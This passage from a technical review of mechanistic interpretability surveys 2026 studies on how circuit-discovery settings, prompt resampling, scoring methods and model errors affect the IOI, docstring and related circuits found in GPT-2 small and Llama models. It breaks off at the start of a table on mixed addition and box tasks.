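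## One task analysed in 15,840 ways

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed the test. Many of the same settings also affect which circuit a search finds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, to count how often two analysts would describe the same model differently.

Mahale is motivated by a legal requirement. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system". A circuit could supply that, but Mahale argues that such a filing is useful only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and the same tool, would file something compatible.

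### Seven settings and a fixed rule

Mahale took every option from published code and ran the searches with the software library that Miller and colleagues had released.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective (what the search scores edges by) | 7 |
| Ablation | 7 |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
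| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed (which prompts the search samples) | 5 |

Two of the ablations don't use corrupted prompts, and the other five can use any of the four kinds, so there are 22 combinations of ablation and prompt. One discovery objective crashed on every run because of an error in the library. That left 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 analyses. The searches all use EAP or related gradient-based methods, so the analyses don't cover ACDC or Edge Pruning.

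A fixed rule then turns each circuit into a statement for the documentation. In the main version, the statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale committed to the rule and the analysis plan before the main run, which prevented adjusting them later to get a more striking result.

### How often two analyses disagree

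The flip rate F is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all statements c

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. Suppose ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 between three statements. Of the 10×9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28 agree, so F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. With nine possible statements and thousands of analyses, F can't go much above 0.89, its value when all nine are equally common.

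In 8,279 of the analyses, no circuit met the threshold, so there was nothing to state. Among the other 7,561, the flip rate was 0.732, meaning that 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The statements were distributed as follows:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. One is that the model identifies the indirect object with many components, mostly in early layers, and the other is that it uses a few, mostly in late layers.

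Mahale proposes that regulators accept a statement in a filing only if at least 80% of defensible analyses lead to it, or 90% or 95% for a stricter regulator. Here, 41% of analyses led to the most common statement. Mahale also tried a much simpler statement, meant for people affected by an automated decision, which had only two possible versions. The more common version came from 73% of analyses, which is also below the 80% threshold.

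### Standardising one setting at a time

A regulator might try to solve this by prescribing one option for the most troublesome setting. To see how much that would help, Mahale compared only analyses that used the same option for a given setting.

| Setting held fixed | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Metric | 0.594 |
| Ablation | 0.701 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 |
| Size threshold | 0.707 |
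| Kind of corrupted prompt | 0.709 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 |
| Random seed | 0.731 |

The metric matters most, but 59% of pairs still disagree when it is held constant. The ablation, which changed faithfulness scores so much in Miller and colleagues' tests, makes a difference of only three percentage points here, though it strongly affects the circuits themselves. Ablation and corrupted prompts in combination account for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and the metric for less than 1%. Anyone who chose which setting to standardise by looking only at the circuits would therefore choose the wrong one.

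Prescribing all seven settings would end the disagreement, but it would give no reason to think that the resulting circuit was the right one.

### How much of this is circuit size

The selected circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000, which is almost a third of the model's edges, and most are at one extreme or the other. This distorts several of the main numbers.

One of them is the overlap between circuits, which Mahale measured with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap is 4%. But a circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap of more than 2% with one of 500, even if the larger contains the smaller. Mahale's counts of circuits by size imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, which by itself caps the overlap at 4%. The median therefore depends much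 more on the circuits' relative sizes than on whether the searches find the same connections.

Size also explains part of the contradiction between the two most common statements. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, and only "early layers, distributed" is both common enough and plausible for circuits that large, so these circuits account for about two thirds of the analyses behind it. The "late layers, sparse" statements have to come from much smaller circuits.

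Mahale saw the problem and reported the flip rate with circuit size held fixed. It falls to 0.275, a bigger drop than any of the seven settings produces. The rate is 0.271 if the statement also leaves out size and names only the layers. So analysts who agreed on the circuit's exact size would still disagree about its location in 27% of pairs.

Even this figure is an average of very different cases:

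| Edges in circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average disagreement rate is 27%, but it is lowered by the largest circuits, which always agree. At every size up to 2,000 edges, between a third and three fifths of pairs disagree. Only these circuits are small enough to be useful as explanations, so the average understates how often useful circuits disagree.

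The comparison with random circuits also reverses once size is fixed. With all sizes pooled, random circuits had a lower flip rate than discovered ones, 0.677 against 0.732, so the search appeared to do worse than chance. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and MLP block, so all such circuits get the same statement. With size held fixed, the flip rate is 0.423 for random circuits and 0.275 for discovered ones, so the searches do pick up something real about the model.

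### Is every analysis a defensible one?

The flip rate counts all 7,561 analyses equally, including many that produced poor circuits. A third of the analyses ended with a circuit of the smallest size, and circuits of that size gave the right answer on about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Each setting came from published code, but few competent analysts would report a circuit that fails on about half the prompts.

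The same weakness affects Mahale's reply to an important objection, that the circuits might differ in structure but still work alike, as Makou and colleagues found in other experiments. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. So the circuits are not interchangeable. However, the smallest circuits are close to guessing, so a kappa near zero is expected for them. The larger circuits provide better evidence, because their accuracy rose as high as 95% and kappa still never passed 0.05.

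Another concern is that the threshold discarded analyses unevenly across metrics. It removed 0.3% of the analyses that used comprehensiveness (how much the model loses without the circuit) and 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone). Comprehensiveness was meant to account for a quarter of the results but accounted for 52%. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main run but didn't correct for it, so the 73.2% figure applies to an unbalanced sample of the planned analyses.

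Mahale invented the rule for writing statements, and a different rule would give a different flip rate. The boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed had little effect. Nine other ways of drawing them, including halving and doubling the original thresholds, gave flip rates between 0.70 and 0.77. Leaving size out of the statement gave a rate of 0.57. The pass mark also has a weakness, because the company that files the statement declares which analyses count as defensible and could pass by declaring very few.

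Finally, the study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The results are good evidence that an analyst can't treat the output of one run of this software, with settings from the literature, as *the* explanation of the model. They are weaker evidence about how much careful analysts would disagree after discarding the circuits that don't work.

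### When only the prompts change

The random seed, which determines the sample of prompts, had almost no effect on Mahale's statements about layers and size. But those statements are coarse, and the individual edges can change a great deal without affecting them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 to measure how much the edges change.

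Their main test was the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They drew a new set of prompts at random from the original set, keeping the size the same and allowing repeats, and ran the whole search again. They did this 100 times and measured the average overlap between the resulting circuits. The percentages in brackets show how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

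| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap is above 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations passes. They conclude that circuits are harder to identify in larger models, which may be true, but on two of the three tasks the Llama circuits mostly gave different answers from the model. A search that hasn't found a working circuit is unlikely to return the same one twice. The greater-than results are more worrying because those circuits matched the model on 79% of prompts and still had low overlap.

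Averaged over models and tasks, the overlap was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for newly generated sets of prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, redrawing the same prompts appears to disturb a circuit more than replacing them. This could be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. But for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, the share of differing answers was 66% under the bootstrap and 15% with new prompt sets, which suggests that the set-ups differed in some other way. The three averages therefore don't reliably rank what disturbs circuits most.

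To find where the instability starts, Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP's estimates of the same effects, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to an error of about 5% in the average. An error of that size doesn't affect whether an edge with a very high or very low score is included, but it can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

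Changing the settings had larger effects. On greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues switched from average signals to corrupted ones and combined the scores from different prompts by their median instead of their sum. The overlap with their reference circuit fell to 0.086, or 3 shared edges out of 35, though both circuits matched the model about equally well. On IOI, a variant of EAP-IG that uses only the gradients at the two end points had an overlap of 0.071 with the reference circuit, or 1 shared edge out of 14. Neither of these circuits matched the model well, as each gave a different answer from it on 69% of prompts.

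A wider sweep of 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small gave more encouraging results. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, so more than 98% were excluded by every search. About half of the 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits. The paper's list of the most common edges shows only four in over 80% of the circuits, although its text gives the number as seven. It seems that a small core of edges appears under most settings and a few hundred others appear only under some.

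Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate two possible causes of this instability. Some of it may come from having too few prompts or imprecise estimates, which could be improved. But several different circuits may also explain the behaviour equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out.

### A steadier way to score edges

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the instability from resampling by improving the score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), multiplies the gradient at each step between the two prompts by the change during that step:

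CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is one number in the edge's signal at step k, and g_k is the gradient there. The two methods differ when a signal changes at an uneven pace. This example, adapted from the paper, has two edges and three steps:

| | Edge A: change | Edge A: gradient | Edge B: change | Edge B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
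| Step 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge A's signal changes most in step 2, when the output doesn't respond to it. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and edge B's is 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives edge A 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and edge B 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it ranks the weaker edge first. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the order.)

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges in the same order as exact patching if the output is a sum of separate branches, one for each edge. In real transformers, later layers process the combined output of earlier ones, so the theorem gives reason to expect better rankings but does not guarantee them.

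For the practical test, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found from each set. They repeated this for three tasks and four models, up to Pythia-2.8B, testing each template separately. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they were not consistently more faithful. With CEAP, the analyst still has to make the other choices, and the circuits still depend on how the prompts are phrased.

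### Keeping what every setting agrees on

Another approach is to try several settings and keep only the edges that survive all of them. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. Researchers prune these graphs with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several pairs of thresholds and counts how often each edge survives. Edges that survive under every pair form the core, others that survive under at least half are "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

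The pairs of node and edge thresholds have to prune in different ways. If each pair only pruned harder than the last, the edges common to all of them would be the ones the strictest pair keeps. Parekh therefore combines a strict node threshold with a lenient edge threshold, and vice versa.

Across nine pairs of thresholds, any two pruned graphs overlapped by only about a third on average, which confirms that the thresholds matter. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the full set of surviving edges, yet it kept 81% and 89% of the full graph's total edge weight, respectively. On 20 prompts, Parekh also replaced the signals in the core's nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer 57% as much as patching every surviving node did, while patching the same number of random nodes shifted it 20% as much.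 But in Gemma, the core held more edge weight than an equally large random selection of surviving edges on only 37 of 50 prompts.

Parekh acknowledges that CIRCUS offers no guarantee about errors. All the pruned graphs come from one set of scores, so an edge with a wrong score can survive every pruning. The experiments vary only the pruning thresholds and use short factual prompts. The method would also be hard to apply across settings as varied as Mahale's, because a core can't be larger than the smallest circuit that goes into it, and a third of Mahale's circuits have ten edges.

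### A guarantee against changed prompts

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee, but only against changes to the set of prompts. The method runs a search such as EAP-IG 1,000 times, and before each run it deletes each prompt with a high probability p. It certifies an edge as in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs, say 90%, include it, and as out if more than that share exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the edge out.

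Suppose someone now replaces r of the prompts. In a share pʳ of the runs, the method deletes all r replacements, so those votes can't change. At most 1 − pʳ of the votes can, and the edge keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. This gives the number of changes that a certified edge can withstand:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For IOI, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, which gives r = 9. The guarantee also covers added and removed prompts. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the number of runs was limited.

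Their theorem states that certified edges remain certified after the changes, but their proof establishes a slightly weaker result, that these edges keep a majority. An edge's share could fall from 91% to 60%, in which case a new certification would abstain on it.

The largest guarantees also look doubtful. For greater-than, Anani and colleagues report protection against 50 changes with p = 0.99, but their set has only 100 prompts, so a run keeps one prompt on average and about 37% of runs keep none. An edge could win 90% of the votes only if the search also returned it in most of the empty runs. The IOI figure doesn't have this problem, because at p = 0.95 a run keeps five prompts on average and is almost never empty.

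None of this protects against a change of ablation, metric or search method, so two analysts could each certify a different circuit for the same behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, far too many for a person to read as an explanation.

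## Prompts that the model answers wrongly

Most of the tests so far reward a circuit for giving the right answer, but a circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also reproduce the model's wrong answers. For example, after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small gives "Courtney" a higher probability than "Sara". A circuit that answers "Sara" does better than the model on the task but fails to explain the model's behaviour. Either the circuit leaves out whatever raised "Courtney" above "Sara", or the ablation destroyed it.

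In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens. For each prompt they fix a list of candidate answers, and the candidate with the highest logit counts as the model's choice. They do the same for the circuit, then calculate how often the two agree, separately for the prompts that the model gets right and wrong:

A_ok = P(circuit's choice = model's choice, given that the model is right)

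A_err = P(circuit's choice = model's choice, given that the model is wrong)

To agree on an error, the circuit has to pick the same wrong answer as the model. A different wrong answer counts as a disagreement. ("Error" here means a wrong answer from the model, not the part of a layer's output that a transcoder fails to reproduce.)

### Indirect objects

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran four circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right. One was the published circuit, and the others came from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning.

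| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | A_ok, mean | A_err, mean | A_ok, resampling | A_err, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

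The task has only two candidate names, so random guessing would match half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, all four circuits match fewer than half, so they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. The published circuit is right on about 99.4% of prompts and the model on 99.1%.

These three searches were all set up to minimise the KL divergence from the model's own predictions, including its mistakes, so the failures can't be explained by a search that rewards right answers. The best circuit, which EAP-IG found, contains a fifth of the model's edges and still missed more than half of the errors under mean ablation.

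Resampling raised every circuit's agreement with the model on prompts the model answers wrongly, and lowered agreement on prompts it answers correctly. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because a circuit that receives more disruptive signals will sometimes output the wrong name.

### Tasks on which mistakes are common

The docstring model gets 35% of its prompts wrong. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) originally judged their circuit by its own accuracy. Its eight heads chose the right parameter 42% of the time, against 56% for the full model, and adding three more heads brought the circuit to 58%. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the circuit reproduces the model's errors, because the two could be wrong on different prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak also found that removing two heads from the full model raised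 its accuracy to 72%, so those heads contributed to its mistakes, but the published circuit leaves them out.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the eight-head circuit under mean ablation, it matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. Resampling cut the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, but it did so by lowering agreement on correct prompts to 47.2%, and a small gap is a good result only if agreement is high on both kinds of prompt.

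EAP-IG's docstring circuit is an exception. Under mean ablation, it matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. The task has 14 candidates, so matching an error means giving the same one of 13 wrong answers as the model, which is very unlikely to happen this often by chance. Circuit discovery can therefore find a circuit that reproduces many of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for harder tasks from the MIB benchmark, including school science questions in three models and subtraction in Llama 3.1. On the harder set of science questions, Gemma 2 got 430 of the 1,119 prompts used in the search (38.4%) wrong. The circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The circuits for this model and task had a CMD of 0.05, where 0 is perfect, but CMD gives most of its weight to much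 larger circuits.

### Rare mistakes and close calls

The rarity of errors may partly explain why the IOI searches missed them, since the model answered only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the search wrongly. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because in the Gemma result a gap of 26 points remained when the model answered well over a third of the prompts wrongly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this on IOI. They reran ACDC with the existing errors given half of the total weight, which raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% and lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search with 500 errors and 500 correct prompts did slightly better, at 44.2% and 91.4%. The rarity of errors therefore matters, but correcting for it still leaves a gap of about 50 points between agreement on errors and agreement on correct prompts. At GPT-2 small's usual error rate, the reweighted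 circuit would match the model on about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts, but on about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

Another possibility is that the model gets these prompts wrong by only a narrow margin. If it prefers "Courtney" by only 0.3 logits, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to flip the answer, as it would be on a prompt the model answers correctly by an equally narrow margin. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to match each error with a correctly answered prompt whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

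| Setting | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, published circuit, mean ablation | 84 points | 80 points |
| IOI, published circuit, resampling | 51 points | 31 points |
| IOI, EAP-IG, mean ablation | 57 points | 40 points |
| IOI, EAP-IG, resampling | 46 points | 22 points |
| Docstring, published circuit, mean ablation | 41 points | 37 points |
| Docstring, EAP-IG, mean ablation | −4 points | −13 points |

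Close calls, where the model chose its answer by a narrow margin, explain much of the gap between right answers and errors in some rows and almost none of it in others. They matter most for the science questions. On the harder set, Llama's circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of those with narrow margins, which is lower than its 54.9% on errors. In that setting, the circuit is bad at close calls in general. For Gemma on the easier questions, circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points when errors were compared with right answers that had similar margins. The subtraction result is weak evidence because only 20 of 56 errors could be paired.

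Matching the margins doesn't rule out a general lean towards the right answer. If a circuit added 1.0 to every logit difference, a correct prompt with a margin of 0.3 would stay correct, and an error with the same margin would become a right answer. The gap between them in agreement with the model would then be as wide as possible. The circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning do overshoot the model on average, with faithfulness scores of 1.17 and 1.49.

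A lean of this kind should be easy to cancel by adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the published circuit, with a constant that lowered agreement on correct prompts by about 0.4 points, and error agreement reached only 20.4%. A larger constant would recover more errors but lower agreement on correct prompts further. On multiple-choice questions, a simple correction sometimes worked better. For Qwen 2.5 on the harder science questions, adding a separate constant for each answer option raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and agreement on correct prompts from 59.3% to 70.3%. Much of that circuit's disagreement with the model may therefore have come from a misplaced preference for certain options.

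### Adding the missing parts

If the published IOI circuit omits whatever causes the errors, then restoring the right parts should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched for these parts among all 144 attention heads at 25 kinds of position, such as the last token or the second mention of the subject. Apart from the 26 already in the circuit, that left 3,574 possible additions. The MLP blocks were active throughout, as in the original study. The search went as follows:

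1. Use gradients to estimate how much each missing head-and-position node would help the circuit to reproduce the model's errors without losing its right answers.
2. Take the most promising nodes and test them exactly, alone and in groups, on 42,584 prompts that include 463 errors.
3. Keep the group with the best score, which rewards error agreement and penalises both the number of additions and any drop of more than half a point in agreement on correct prompts.
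4. Repeat, and remove earlier additions that no longer help.
5. On separate prompts, shrink the result for as long as it keeps at least 90% of the largest improvement found.

This left 63 additions to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model answered wrongly, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on the wrong answers and lowered it from 99.3% to 98.9% on the right ones. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's wrong answers and 106 fewer of its right answers, so it agreed with the model slightly more often overall, unlike the reweighted ACDC circuit.

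Random additions of heads with a similar structure also raised error agreement, to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. Roughly a quarter of the improvement therefore comes from having more heads of any kind, and the rest depends on which heads are added. The repair also worked under resampling, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct prompts from 91.4% to 97.7%. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, it lowered agreement on correct prompts by 0.85 points, more than the half point that Zhang and colleagues had meant to allow.

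The repaired circuit is also much harder to describe because it has 89 nodes instead of 26. Wang and colleagues sorted the original 26 attention heads into a few groups with clear functions, but nobody has done that for the 63 new nodes.

### How a bone changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced two of the routes by which the additions produce the 137 recovered errors. The more important one runs through the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name.

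To check this, they patched only the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

They also tested the effect of the object without changing the prompt, by replacing what the added heads read from the object's position with what the heads would have read if the object had been a snack. The circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects the answer mostly, but not only, by changing which name the model inhibits. It is still unknown which properties of a bone matter.

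The other route starts in the first layer, where five of the added heads alter the model's representation of the correct name. The name movers then retrieve that name less, and the negative name movers, which lower the logit of whatever they retrieve, retrieve it more. Patching this change alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

In these traces, most of the recovered errors pass through the circuit's own S-inhibition heads and name movers. This weakens the best defence of the published circuit, which is that Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name, and that its mistakes come from some other mechanism that interferes. The published account describes these heads correctly but leaves out an input to them that sometimes leads to the wrong name. Wang and colleagues list fixing model errors among the uses of this kind of research, and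 that would require knowing about this input.

The averages used to test the circuit came from prompts that mention many different objects, so they lose whatever an excluded head would have contributed about a bone in particular. This helps explain how the object went missing.

There are other signs that the object matters. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that it did because kisses and necklaces kept appearing among their circuit's worst failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 IOI prompts about "the keys" but only 19 of 255 about seven other objects. Their measure is stricter because the model must produce the right name as its next word, not just prefer it to the other name. In many of these failures, the model may therefore have produced a word such as "the" rather than the wrong name.

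They also looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal signals as features that are rarely active. The feature most strongly linked to failure responds to cryptographic keys. Removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is evidence against the explanation that the model fails because it confuses the meanings of "keys". In other random samples of prompts, the model still failed on "the keys", but a different feature was usually most strongly linked to failure.

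### Why an average hides the errors

GPT-2 small gets about 9 in 1,000 IOI prompts wrong. Suppose its logit difference is 3.6 on the other 991 and −0.7 on those 9, which gives an average of 3.56. A circuit that matches the model exactly on the 991 but has a logit difference of +0.7 on the 9 has an average of 3.57. Its faithfulness, measured by comparing the two averages, is almost perfect even though it reproduces none of the model's errors.

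Counting matched answers instead of averaging logits doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors unless those errors are counted separately. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, scored circuits by how often they gave the model's own answer, including its mistakes. The published IOI circuit scored 99.00% on 100 test prompts. At the usual error rate, the model would get about one of those prompts wrong, so the circuit could have earned that score without reproducing the error.

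The follow-up also shows that ranking circuits by faithfulness can favour the wrong one. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method, on four tasks in trained language models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts, even though both scores used resampling.

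### Choosing what the model does well

Many studies don't encounter this problem because they start from tasks or prompts that the model handles well. Mueller and colleagues write that a model should generally be good at a task for a mechanistic analysis of it to be meaningful. In the part of their benchmark on finding individual variables inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition, they discard any pair of prompts if the model answers either one wrongly. They mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

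One good reason for this is that there may be no consistent mechanism to find if the model only guesses. Another is that the usual faithfulness formula can fail on a prompt that the model gets wrong, because its denominator can be zero or negative.

Even when a model can't do a task, there is still something to explain. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice questions for GPT-2 small "because there is no circuit in the model for it". Mueller and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on these questions at 6%, but it still produces an output every time, and some computation in the model determines that output.

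Selecting for success also limits later checks, because the tasks that best suit circuit discovery often produce too few errors to measure error agreement. Zhang and colleagues had to omit greater-than because earlier researchers had reported no errors on it, and two of the benchmark's tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on the test questions.

### Starting from the mistakes

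A few researchers look directly for the source of errors. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied why language models close the wrong number of brackets in code. For each attention head and a large selection of neurons in seven models, the researchers checked which closing token the component's own output favoured. Most components were reliable for only one number of brackets and added noise for the others. In CodeLlama-7B, a single head was almost always right for one to four brackets, while the whole model's average accuracy was 96%.

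One study concluded that the models it tested have sound mechanisms but that faulty ones sometimes overpower them. Amplifying the most reliable parts by up to a factor of two raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. This shows that the right signal was present, but amplification would also work if the signal were too weak even without interference from faulty mechanisms. Researchers have explained some arithmetic mistakes in roughly this second way, as cases where the model's rules of thumb give the right answer too little support.

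In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual definition of a circuit by searching for a small set of units in the MLP blocks whose suppression corrects a model's errors without changing its right answers. On a set of mathematics problems that a model mostly got wrong, they found such a set with 1.4% of the units, and retraining only those units raised accuracy from 6.0% to 75.5%. This repair is useful, but it is weak evidence about where the mistakes came from, because switching off one part of a model can compensate for a fault in another.

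## Rephrased prompts and changed formats

Researchers usually make IOI prompts from a small set of templates, but GPT-2 small can also find the indirect object in sentences that fit none of them. If a circuit explains how the model does this, it should still match the model when the wording changes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the published circuit on prompts that its algorithm should be unable to solve (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

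### Prompts that repeat both names

The published algorithm discards the name that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani and colleagues created DoubleIO prompts by adding "Mary was happy" between "When John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. TripleIO prompts add another sentence that mentions Mary a third time, so discarding the most repeated name would leave John, the wrong answer.

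| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Published circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on the new prompts but still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, with odds of about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO. The circuit does much better than the model, even though the algorithm it is supposed to implement should fail on these prompts.

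The ablation causes this success. The published circuit includes duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", the position that mattered in the original prompts. Mean ablation replaces their signals everywhere else with averages, including at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore receive the information that John is repeated but not that Mary is, and they steer the name movers away from John but not from Mary. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject (S2). In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Whoever runs the test must know which name is the subject to choose which signals to keep, so the test gives the circuit the answer.

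To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original path patching on them. They found the same 26 heads, but the published circuit lacked connections from the extra mentions of Mary. DoubleIO needs 10 edges beyond the original 110, two for each of the three duplicate-token heads and two previous-token heads. TripleIO needs another 10 for the third "Mary". Adding these edges reduces the circuit's logit difference in favor of Mary and brings it closer to the model's, at 77% of the model's value on DoubleIO and 79% on TripleIO.

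Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is true of the heads but not of the published algorithm, which doesn't specify which name to discard when both are repeated. Two of the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be how the model usually gets the right answer, but it is unclear why they attend more to John. They suggest that an early previous-token head is responsible, because it attends mainly to whichever name came first. It is puzzling, then, that the model does better when Mary comes first, since this head should then pass on more information about Mary's repetition and so steer the model away from her.

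### Two tasks in one circuit

Nainani and colleagues knew exactly how their prompts differed. The search that Rai and colleagues ran on a mixture of addition and box questions gave no sign that the prompts differed at all. A box question lists objects and their boxes, such as "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B", then asks what one box contains. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with each circuit limited to 5% of the edges:

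| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
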